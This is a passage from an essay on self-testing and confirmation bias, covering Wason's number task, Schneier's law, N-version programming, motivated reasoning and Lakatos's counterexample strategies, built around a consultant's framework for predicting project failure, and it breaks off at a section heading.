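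Auxiliary assumptions can also make a theory look better supported than it is. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues re-examined two influential papers on how people remember what they have just seen. One theory holds that people remember three or four items and completely forget the rest. Its rival holds that they keep some information about every item, however poor. Both papers favoured the first theory. When the researchers gave both theories matching auxiliary assumptions, for example about people's bias towards one answer, the theories fitted most of the data equally well, and the rival did better in one experiment. The original conclusions had depended on the auxiliary assumptions, even though specialists had stated both theories as precise mathematical models.

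Protecting a theory can't be a fault in itself, since everyone does it. One difference between good and bad excuses is whether the excuse can itself be shown to be wrong. Le Verrier also tried to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers gave it up because nobody could find it or explain why it should be invisible. Vulcan was a legitimate excuse, even though it was false, because astronomers could look for it.

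Boudry suggests two signs that an excuse for a failed prediction is an evasion. It could explain away any result, and people use it only when they need it. In his example, an astrologer's prediction from a client's birth date fails, and the astrologer then says that the position of the stars at conception also matters. Hardly anyone knows when they were conceived, so this excuse could rescue any prediction. The astrologer also never mentions conception when a prediction comes true.

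Suppose a project collapses without showing any of the five signs, and the consultant says the budget had been changing all along but the finance department hid it. That is a fair defence if the consultant says where in the accounts the changes should appear, looks there, and accepts the project as a counterexample if they are missing. The consultant should also look just as hard for hidden budget changes in the projects that succeeded. If most of those had them too, the sign is useless for telling which projects will collapse.

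An author may be right to keep a framework after a bad result. Boudry accepts that an excuse nobody can test today may become testable later, and that real disputes often have no clear moment when patching a theory becomes unreasonable. Lakatos adds that scientists didn't reject Newton's theory over Mercury's orbit until Einstein's was available to replace it. But a challenge the author has explained away but not yet followed up is undecided, so it doesn't belong among the 40 survivals.

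### Failing without a wrong prediction

Popper meant falsifiability to separate science from non-science. Lakatos complains that the philosopher A. J. Ayer invented the myth that Popper also used it to decide which statements have meaning. Frameworks in mathematics, philosophy and ethics can fail even if they predict no observations.

In mathematics, a single counterexample disproves a general claim. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone who claimed that it always gives a prime could truthfully report that the claim had survived 40 tests. But the claim fails at n = 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A set of axioms can also fail, if it can be used to prove both a statement and its negation.

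An invented case can also count against a philosophical theory. Vogel created Roxanne, a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable, as a counterexample to reliabilism. In its simplest form, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Because Roxanne's gauge happens to work, reliabilism implies that she is justified in believing what it reads and, after a few more inferences, in believing that it is reliable. Most philosophers who discuss the case find that result unacceptable.

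The Duhem-Quine problem applies here too, because a reliabilist can blame a different assumption. As Titelbaum explains, a reliabilist can deny that people are always justified in believing whatever follows from their other justified beliefs. A reliabilist can also accept Roxanne's reasoning. The philosopher James Van Cleve argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, so a reliabilist could accept bootstrapping as the less bad option.

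An ethical framework can fail by requiring incompatible actions. "Always keep your promises" and "never lie" conflict for anyone who has promised to tell a lie. A framework can also fail by implying something its author can't accept. If a rule of always saving the most lives implies that a surgeon should kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others, its author has to give up the rule, limit it, or accept the killing. Some authors sincerely accept such conclusions. But if an author accepts every one, however repugnant, and says each time that ordinary moral opinion must be mistaken, no example of this kind can count against the framework.

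### Writing down what would count as a break

Popper's standard of intellectual honesty, as Lakatos describes it, was to state exactly when one would give up one's position. An author can do this before each challenge. The consultant might write, "If a project shows at least four signs in its first six months, and finishes within 10% of its original budget and schedule, that is a break." The note should also name the records the consultant will use for the project's cost and finish date, so that the consultant can't choose between sources after reading them. For an ethical framework, the author could list a few unacceptable verdicts and then work out whether the framework implies any of them.

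The timing matters because a reader normally sees only one outcome. Spee could tell that every answer led to a conviction because he had heard many women's confessions, but someone who attended one trial would have heard only that this woman's calm proved her guilt. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance. A client who reads that a project "confirmed" the five signs can't tell what the consultant would have said if the project had ended differently, unless the consultant wrote that down beforehand.

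Even when the condition for a break is written down, the test can be too easy to pass. If the consultant promised to accept a break only when a project with all five signs finished at half its budget, there would probably never be one. So the consultant should also estimate how often a break would occur if the signs were worthless. Suppose half of all large projects finish within 10% of their budget and schedule. If the signs are unrelated to success, about half of the projects with at least four signs should then break the framework. If the consultant picked ten projects with at least four signs at random, without knowing how they had ended, a framework with worthless signs would survive all ten only about once in a thousand times.

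## Which challenges does an author miss, and does playing the critic help?

An author who has written down what would count as a break still has to think of cases to try. This is hard because the misunderstanding that caused a flaw in the framework may also keep the author from thinking of the case that would expose it.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an example from the 1980s, in which students wrote a program that had to check, among other things, whether three radar echoes lay in a straight line. One way to do this is to pick one of the points and measure the angle between the lines running from it to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees, which means the chosen point is between the others, or if it is zero, which means the chosen point is at one end. More than one student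 forgot one of these cases. Someone who doesn't think of a case while writing a program will probably not think of it when choosing test points either, so the program will pass.

The consultant is in a similar position. A consultant who believes that projects fail because of budgets and sponsors will choose signs about budgets and sponsors, and will then imagine a sceptical client asking about them. The same belief that kept rock out of the five signs also keeps the consultant from thinking of a challenge like a tunnel that opened years late because the rock was harder than expected.

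### Schneier's law

Cryptographers have long known about this problem. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, told amateur designers that anyone, from a clueless beginner to the best cryptographer, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". He wrote that the hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of trying. In 2004 the writer Cory Doctorow called this Schneier's law and extended it to all security systems.

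*Schneier's Law* traces the idea to Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, who wrote in 1864 that everyone who knows a little about deciphering is convinced they can make a cipher nobody else can read. The historian David Kahn later described the same conviction in *The Codebreakers*. Schneier thinks his own point is slightly different. Babbage and Kahn wrote about people's faith in their own cleverness, while Schneier objects to people trying to break their own cipher, failing, and then offering the failure as evidence that it is secure.

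Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, made this kind of mistake as a college student in the early 1970s. In a passage from PGP's documentation that a reader quotes below Schneier's post, Zimmermann recalls inventing a scheme that he thought even government agencies couldn't crack. Years later he found the same scheme in several introductory textbooks, where cracking it was a simple homework exercise. He presumably would never have proposed the scheme if he had known the elementary technique that breaks it.

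Schneier connects his law with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill in a field overrate themselves, partly because they lack the skill to notice their own mistakes. That fits Zimmermann as a student, but it can't fully explain the law, which is also supposed to cover the best cryptographers. They know far more attacks than a student does and have smaller blind spots, but they still can't try an attack that hasn't occurred to them.

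### Wason's three numbers

People can also miss the decisive test when it needs no special knowledge. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them. After each set, Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident they had found it.

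The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Most students thought of something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. Wason said yes each time. But any set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a student could have tried such sets forever without hearing a no. To find the mistake, the student had to try a set that broke their own rule, such as 2, 4, 7, and see that it fitted too.

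Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The six tried an average of 8 sets before announcing a rule, and the 22 averaged fewer than 4. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first set became all or part of the rule they announced. They started with an idea, chose tests it was bound to pass, and became confident in it.

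Hearing that they were wrong helped many students. Thirteen announced just one wrong rule, and ten of those found the right one at their next attempt. But in more than half of cases, the first set a student tried after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Some students reworded a rejected rule and apparently took it for a new one. One student, who gave up after 45 minutes, announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, and then that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule.

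As Wason points out, real life has no experimenter to announce that a conclusion is wrong. The consultant, working alone, could remain where these students were just before their first announcement, confident in a rule that no one else had checked.

### When looking for a "yes" is sensible

Psychologists often cite Wason's result as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this was unfair to the students, who in their view were using a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where one expects the answer to be yes. Such a test can still show that a guess is wrong, depending on how the guess relates to the truth.

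One circle can represent all the sets of numbers that fit the guess "goes up by two", and another all the sets that fit the true rule. The two circles can be arranged in five ways.

| Position of the circles | A true rule that would produce it | What would show that the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The guess lies inside the rule | Any increasing numbers | Only a set that breaks the guess, such as 2, 4, 7 |
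| The two overlap | Any three even numbers | A set that fits the guess, such as 1, 3, 5, or one that breaks it, such as 4, 6, 2 |
| The rule lies inside the guess | Consecutive even numbers | Only a set that fits the guess, such as 1, 3, 5 |
| The two are separate | None, because 2, 4, 6 fits both | Any set that fits the guess |
| The two coincide | Numbers that go up by two | Nothing, because the guess is right |

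Wason deliberately used the first arrangement, in which positive tests can never reveal the mistake, but in the third arrangement only positive tests can reveal it. Someone trying to discover the rule usually cannot tell which arrangement they are in.

Klayman and Ha show that outside the laboratory, positive tests are often more likely than negative tests to find a mistake. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 large projects fail, and 200 projects have the five signs, of which 150 fail. Then 50 projects with the signs succeed, and 50 without them fail. If the consultant checks a project with the signs, the chance of finding a mistake is 50 in 200, or one in four. If they check a project without the signs, it is 50 in 800, or one in 16. Positive tests have this advantage whenever the event is fairly rare and the framework predicts it about as often as it happens.

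So the consultant would be right to spend time on projects that had the five signs, provided they chose them without knowing the outcomes. But starting from famous failures and looking for the signs, as they did in 30 of the challenges, can only reveal failures that lacked the signs, not successes that had them. Suppose the signs are present in 900 of the 1,000 projects, including all 200 failures. The consultant could then check every failure without finding anything wrong. If they instead picked projects that had the signs and looked up the outcomes, they would find that seven out of nine had succeeded.

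Which mistakes are worth looking for also depends on how much harm they would do. In Klayman and Ha's examples, a manager who is afraid of hiring somebody incompetent should check the people who passed the selection, while a doctor facing a dangerous infection should check the people who tested negative. A client who plans to cancel every project that shows the five signs is more like the manager, since each false alarm would cancel a good project.

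### Different authors, same mistakes

An author who knows about blind spots might ask a colleague to write some of the challenges. This helps more if two people who work separately tend to miss different things.

Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail on different inputs. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and they rarely fail on the same ones, the majority will almost never be wrong. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on the A310's wings, with a backup for when they disagreed.

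John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the computer scientists who described the error about straight lines, tested this hope in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes called for launching an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same instructions and were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

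Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in slightly less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

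Training at the same university doesn't seem to explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all affected programs from both universities. They didn't blame the instructions either, which they had rewritten after another team ran into ambiguities in an earlier version. In one shared fault, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. That is true in pure mathematics for angles up to 180 degrees, but computers round numbers, so the two comparisons give different answers in borderline cases. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

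Overconfidence doesn't explain it well either. Twenty-one of the students estimated their programs' reliability at between 75% and 100%, and most of the programs were more reliable than their authors thought.

Some joint failures did not come from a shared misconception. The cosine mistake made two programs fail on the same test only eight times. Some inputs may be hard enough that different people get them wrong for different reasons. That would be a problem for the consultant too, because a colleague who thinks about projects differently could still miss the difficult cases.

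Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs had the same fault. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but the smallest circle that contains the points can be much smaller, for instance when the points are nearly in a line.

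Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for one program would have been about 173. Voting helped least with mistakes that most of the group shared. Similarly, a colleague may catch the consultant's careless slips but miss what everyone in their profession takes for granted.

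### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that whole scientific communities have blind spots of this kind. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he points out that scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the ones they have considered. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well and that later scientists came to accept. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

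One of his main examples is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of a parent's body gives off tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells and build the same part in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material, with nothing passing from the parent's limbs and organs. Darwin was famous for collecting facts that counted against his ideas, but he couldn't use an alternative he hadn't conceived of to decide which facts to collect.

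The philosopher Michael Devitt has replied that scientific methods have improved greatly since then, so past failures are a poor guide to how well today's theories will do. That may be a good defence of modern physics or genetics, where thousands of people with different training and better instruments look for mistakes, but it gives little support to the new framework of a consultant who has none of those advantages.

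Wason's experiment is somewhat reassuring, because his students could refute their own rule without conceiving of the true one. They only had to change a set that had fitted so that it broke their rule, then check whether the new set fitted too. An author can often do the same. The consultant could list what the 40 projects had in common and look for projects that differed in each respect, such as a smaller budget, another country or a public client, without any theory about why these should matter. This works as long as they notice the feature. Everything that could vary in a set of three numbers is easy to see, but somebody who has spent a whole career in software may not think of "it was software" as a feature of a project at all.

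### Does it help to argue against oneself?

Authors who report trying to break their own work have usually played the critic, which is more deliberate than what Wason's students did. Psychologists have tested several ways of playing the critic, and most help a little.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments. In one, people weighed new evidence on a social issue they already had opinions about, and in the other, they tested an impression of somebody's personality. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to consider the opposite, which in the first experiment meant asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did, so an author's promise to be objective is less useful than a specific exercise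 like this one.

Later researchers have mostly tried the technique on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by such a number if they first listed arguments against it. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports more mixed results. Among people who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite rated a supplier lower on cost and put the chance of using it again at 68% rather than 74%. Both differences were fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Service ratings hardly changed.

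When the technique works, it may do so without uncovering mistakes. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of ways to reduce bias, suggests that people who think of an opposing possibility may settle on an estimate between the two, or feel less sure and move toward the middle. That helps if their first estimate was too extreme. If the consultant goes from 95% to 80% sure of the five signs, they may be closer to the truth, but they still won't have thought of a railway.

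In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone. But averaging in a second guess made immediately helped only about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Sara Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment in a preregistered 2014 study and again found a gain both immediately and after three weeks.

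Part of the error in a person's guess varies randomly from one attempt to the next, so averaging their guesses reduces it. The rest comes from what the person believes, and will be much the same three weeks later. Another person's guess helps more because some of their beliefs are different.

Arguing against a first guess seems to work better than just guessing again. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked people to date historical events, then to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy a little more than half as much as averaging the first answer with someone else's. This is encouraging for authors, although finding reasons why a date might be too early is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a theory.

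Groups often appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the plan whatever they really think. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments concluded that this leads to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. But in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) found that a group member who truly disagreed stimulated the others' thinking more than any of three versions of the devil's advocate role. One likely reason is that people discount objections from somebody who is only playing a part. An author who plays the critic alone has a further handicap, because they know the framework's answer to each objection before they raise it.

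The most effective change to Wason's task was to give people a second rule to find, without asking them to be more critical. As Klayman and Ha recount, Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980) told people that every set of three numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED", and asked them to find the rule for each. Increasing numbers were DAX and everything else was MED, so the task was logically unchanged. People did much better, even though they tried to refute their guesses even less often than usual, because looking for examples of a MED led them to try sets they would otherwise have ignored. The consultant could copy this by writing a second framework, for recognising projects that will succeed, and collecting cases for it just as eagerly. Any project that fit both frameworks would then count against at least one of them.

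### What authors know that nobody else does

There is a good case for the author as critic, because the author knows which step took three attempts, which term they never properly defined, and which example they left out because it was awkward. An outsider might need weeks to find any of this. Knight and Leveson's students were surprisingly unanimous about which parts of the program had given them the most trouble, so they must have had some sense of where the difficulties were.

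An author may also be willing to work much harder than any outsider. Schneier and his colleagues spent over 1,000 hours analysing their own cipher, Twofish, and breaking simplified versions of it. He said they could not have done that analysis, or trusted it, if the whole team hadn't already broken many other people's ciphers. When he stated his law, he made an exception for experts, writing that a cipher is worth a look if it was designed by one of the world's best cryptographers and they can't break it.

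This knowledge mostly covers weak points the author has already noticed. The consultant may know that "a sponsor who has lost interest" is vague, and can test that sign harder than any client would. But a person who believes that comparing cosines is the same as comparing angles has no reason to list that step as difficult. If the consultant spends all 40 challenges on the parts that worry them, they may improve those parts greatly and never test the assumption that all large projects fail for the same reasons.

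## Who decides whether a challenge succeeded?

A good challenge is wasted if the author explains away the result. Suppose the consultant looks up a hospital building project that showed all five signs and finds that the hospital opened on time and within budget. This should count against the framework. But the consultant notices that the car park opened two months after the wards, decides that the project was late after all, and counts it as another test the framework survived.

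If the consultant has no blind spot, each of the 40 challenges has a 10% chance of exposing a flaw, and surviving them all gives a likelihood ratio of about 68. If the consultant dismisses half of the real breaks, the chance per challenge drops to 5%. A flawed framework then survives all 40 with probability 0.95^40, which is about 13% instead of 1.5%, and the ratio falls to about 8. A client who was 10% confident in the framework at the start should end at about 46%, not 88%.

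This calculation treats each dismissal as an independent coin toss. If the consultant instead has one stock excuse for every break caused by half of the possible flaws, the tests can't rule out those flaws, just as they can't rule out flaws in the blind spot. The ratio then can't exceed 2, and the client's final probability is about 18%.

### Stricter standards for unwelcome evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, measured how people judge studies that contradict their views. From 151 surveyed Stanford students, they picked 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time. The experimenters varied which method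 went with which finding, so a difference in the methods couldn't explain the results. The students then rated how well each study was conducted, from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters' average rating | Opponents' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding that the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study finding that it doesn't | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Each side preferred the study that supported its view. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The gap between the two ratings was 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents, compared with 3.1 and 1.8 in the original study.

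A more famous conclusion from the 1979 experiment has held up less well. The students reported that reading both studies had strengthened their original opinions, and Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart. But every student read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally makes people more extreme.

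So the hospital may well make the consultant a little less sure of the five signs. The client won't find out, because the consultant reports only whether each challenge broke the framework, and counts a slight loss of confidence as a survival.

People also take longer to accept results they don't want. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a paper strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. In *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Decision Science News quotes an article by the psychologist Dan Gilbert that describes the experiment.

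Ditto and Lopez asked people to judge a student's intelligence from a stack of mostly unfavorable cards, and to stop when they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student turned over more cards, looking for something favorable. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a similar pattern. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

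In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) write that political scientists take their own results more or less at face value when the results confirm their hypothesis. When a result contradicts the hypothesis, the researchers look for flaws in the study and recode the variables, and they reconsider the hypothesis only if that fails.

It is less clear that wishful thinking explains these findings. Someone who feels well has good reason to doubt a sign of a dangerous deficiency, and might give the strip more time for that reason alone. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe this as a problem for the whole field, because people usually already believe what they want to be true. Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate the two by asking people whether they supported a policy and whether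 they thought it worked. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study, some without knowing its results. Both wishes and prior beliefs biased their judgements.

The consultant believes in the five signs and also earns money from them. A client can't easily tell whether belief or money led to the excuse about the car park. Removing the money would probably not be enough to prevent such excuses, since a consultant with nothing to sell would still believe in the signs. Hutmacher and colleagues add that motivated reasoning seems especially common when information is ambiguous. It is often ambiguous whether a large project "failed".

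### Rejecting one's own argument

People are also less critical of an argument when they know it is their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. For one problem, this answer and explanation were actually the participant's own, and the researchers told the participant that they had originally given a different answer.

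About half the participants (53%) later said they had noticed the switch. Of the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong (66%) than when it was right (41%).

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they did so. They rarely changed it, and were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). Later, they read one of their own arguments presented as someone else's. Those who didn't notice it was their own rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

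Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of these people may not have been paying attention. The analysis left out everyone who noticed the switch, and those people had tended to do better on the problems. Inattention doesn't easily explain why the remaining participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. However, anyone who had answered wrongly was told that the correct answer was theirs. Some may have kept that answer because it looked right, without finding a fault in their old argument. There seems to be no independent replication of the study.

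The switch also changed two things at once, because participants believed that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues did this deliberately, since disagreement usually makes people examine an argument closely. The consultant might therefore gain little by imagining a stranger had written the excuse about the car park. Giving the excuse to somebody who thinks the hospital was a success would probably help more.

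### Lakatos's hollow cube

In *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos shows mathematicians deciding what to do with counterexamples. The book is mostly a conversation in an imaginary classroom about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The class conjectures that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every polyhedron. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

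The teacher offers a proof by imagining that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. The teacher cuts out one face, stretches the rest flat, divides it into triangles, and removes them one by one until one is left. Removing the first face lowers the total by 1, and none of the later steps changes it. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original total must have been 2.

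A pupil then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. It has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos names the ways of responding to a case like this.

*Monster-barring* means denying that the case counts. A pupil calls the hollow cube a monster and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it. When someone produces two pyramids joined along an edge, the pupil changes the definition again. If he keeps doing this, "polyhedron" will come to mean "solid that fits the formula".

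*Monster-adjustment* means redescribing the case until it fits. One star-shaped solid has 12 faces, each a five-pointed star whose arms pass through the other faces, and its vertices minus edges plus faces come to 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. But if you count the 60 small triangles visible on the outside as the faces, you get 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

*Exception-barring* means accepting the counterexample and narrowing the claim to exclude it, for instance by claiming the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The narrower claim is true, but it leaves out many dented solids that also fit the formula, and it doesn't explain why the hollow cube fails to fit.

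*Lemma-incorporation* means finding the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and making it a condition of the theorem. A hollow cube with one face removed can't be stretched flat, because its inner and outer surfaces aren't connected. The theorem is therefore limited to polyhedra that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. A small cube glued to the middle of a larger cube's face gives 16 vertices − 24 edges + 11 faces = 3. The proof fails here because one face is ring-shaped, so a cut from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it in two. The theorem then also requires that any cut across a face from edge to edge divide it in two.

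Lakatos favoured lemma-incorporation because it improves the theorem and explains the counterexample. Studying awkward cases can also lead to a more general result. A picture frame has a total of 0. Mathematicians eventually found that, for a solid with one connected surface and no ring-shaped faces, each hole through the solid lowers the total by 2. Somebody who had dismissed the picture frame as a monster would have had no reason to look for this rule.

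The consultant could respond to the hospital in any of these ways. Saying that a building isn't really a "project" would be monster-barring, and the excuse about the car park is monster-adjustment. Both save the framework without improving it and leave the record at 40 out of 40. Limiting the five signs to private companies would be exception-barring. The consultant would be admitting that the framework failed in this case, and the limit may make it more accurate, but it doesn't explain why the signs failed.

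To use lemma-incorporation, the consultant would have to explain why the signs should work. Perhaps a changing budget makes projects fail because managers can't hire anyone until it is settled, and the hospital had all its staff from the start. The framework would then apply only where hiring depends on the budget, and a client could check that on other projects.

Refusing to count a case is sometimes fair. A wedding that went over budget is irrelevant to a framework for large corporate projects. But the consultant should be able to point to a definition of "large project" that excluded weddings before this one went over budget.

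### Is closer scrutiny of contrary evidence reasonable?

In 2011 physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They spent months looking for a mistake and found a badly connected cable. Nobody had looked that hard for mistakes in the experiments that agreed with Einstein, and few people would call this unreasonable.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008) distinguishes this kind of scrutiny from dogmatism. In his example, Cebes doesn't believe the soul is immortal, and Socrates gives him an argument that it is. A dogmatic Cebes reasons that because the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a mistake, and he examines it no further. Kelly objects that a dogmatist's beliefs can depend on luck. If two equally reliable experts disagree, the dogmatist will believe whichever spoke first and dismiss the other.

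A more careful Cebes also suspects a mistake, but he studies the argument until he finds a word whose meaning changes halfway through. He wouldn't have looked so closely if he had liked the conclusion. Kelly thinks this doesn't matter, because the flaw is real and is as good a reason to reject the argument as it would be if a believer in immortality had found it.

Kelly similarly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which alternative explanations a person knows about. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. Someone who doubts that the death penalty deters murder will look for another explanation, and if they find a plausible one, they are right to give the comparison less weight.

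He also treats how long to examine something as a practical question, which can depend on whether you have a plane to catch. How confident to be is a separate question. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) accordingly says he defends unequal scrutiny as practically rational.

This is a good defence of each correction Cebes makes, but a much weaker defence of the overall conclusion once we know that Cebes looked for mistakes on only one side. Suppose the five signs are worthless, and of 40 projects that showed them, 20 failed and 20 succeeded, the same rate as for other projects. The records are wrong about one project in five, so they also list 20 failures and 20 successes, but four projects on each list belong on the other. The consultant double-checks only the successes, finds the four mistakes, and moves those projects to the list of failures. The count is now 24 failures and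 16 successes, which makes the signs look right 60% of the time. Every correction was justified, but together they made the total less accurate.

A consultant who knows that they checked only one list can allow for this. If four of the 20 recorded successes were wrong, about four of the 20 recorded failures probably are too, which brings the estimate back to 50%. Similarly, a consultant who looked for special circumstances behind the hospital's success should suspect that some of the failures have explanations they never looked for. The fact that they checked only one side is part of the evidence, so if they ignore it, they are no longer simply following the evidence.

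The physicists were also in a better position than the consultant, because a century of other people's experiments gave them reason to expect a loose cable. The consultant's 40 challenges are supposed to be the reason to trust the five signs, so the consultant can't assume the signs are right when deciding which challenges to count.

### An outside judge, or a rule written beforehand

If an outside judge recognised every real break, the ratio would return to 68 and the client would again end at 88%. A judge who caught only half of the breaks the consultant would have dismissed would still raise the chance of exposure to 7.5% per challenge, which would give a ratio of about 23 and leave the client at about 72%.

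The judge should preferably not know what the framework predicted. The consultant could hand over the hospital's accounts and opening dates without mentioning the five signs, and ask whether the project had failed. The judge might still care about the car park, but wouldn't be looking for a way to save the framework. Outside judges can also be too strict. If a judge wrongly ruled against a sound framework in 1% of challenges, it would have about a one in three chance of failing at least one of the 40.

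Even without an outsider, the car park would not have changed the verdict if a rule written beforehand had defined a hospital as finished when it admits its first patient. But it is hard to write a rule for every case.

Fairer judging adds much less when the author never tries the challenges that matter. With the 80% blind spot, the client's confidence in the framework is 11.9% if the consultant dismisses half of the real breaks, and only 12.2% if the judge is perfect.

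## When does the testing stop, and what happens after a failure?

Even if an outside judge rules on every challenge, the consultant still decides when to stop testing. Many psychology experiments leave this decision out, because the experimenter gives people a fixed set of evidence. Outside the laboratory, people have to decide when they have seen enough. Someone buying a house, for example, looks at one after another and at some point stops looking and chooses.

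Yudkowsky's essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* describes two ways this decision can go wrong. Motivated stopping means ending a search because you like the answer you have, and motivated continuation means prolonging it because you don't. His example of motivated continuation is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher smoked, and tobacco firms paid him as a consultant. Yudkowsky is suspicious of calls for more evidence when the existing evidence points to an unwelcome answer and the extra evidence would be slow and expensive to get. He suspects motivated stopping when somebody settles on a comfortable answer although they could check plenty of quick, cheap evidence.

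A consultant testing their own framework can carry on after a failure, because one odd project doesn't prove much, and then stop later the same day after a string of passes, because that seems like enough.

### Ten passes in a row

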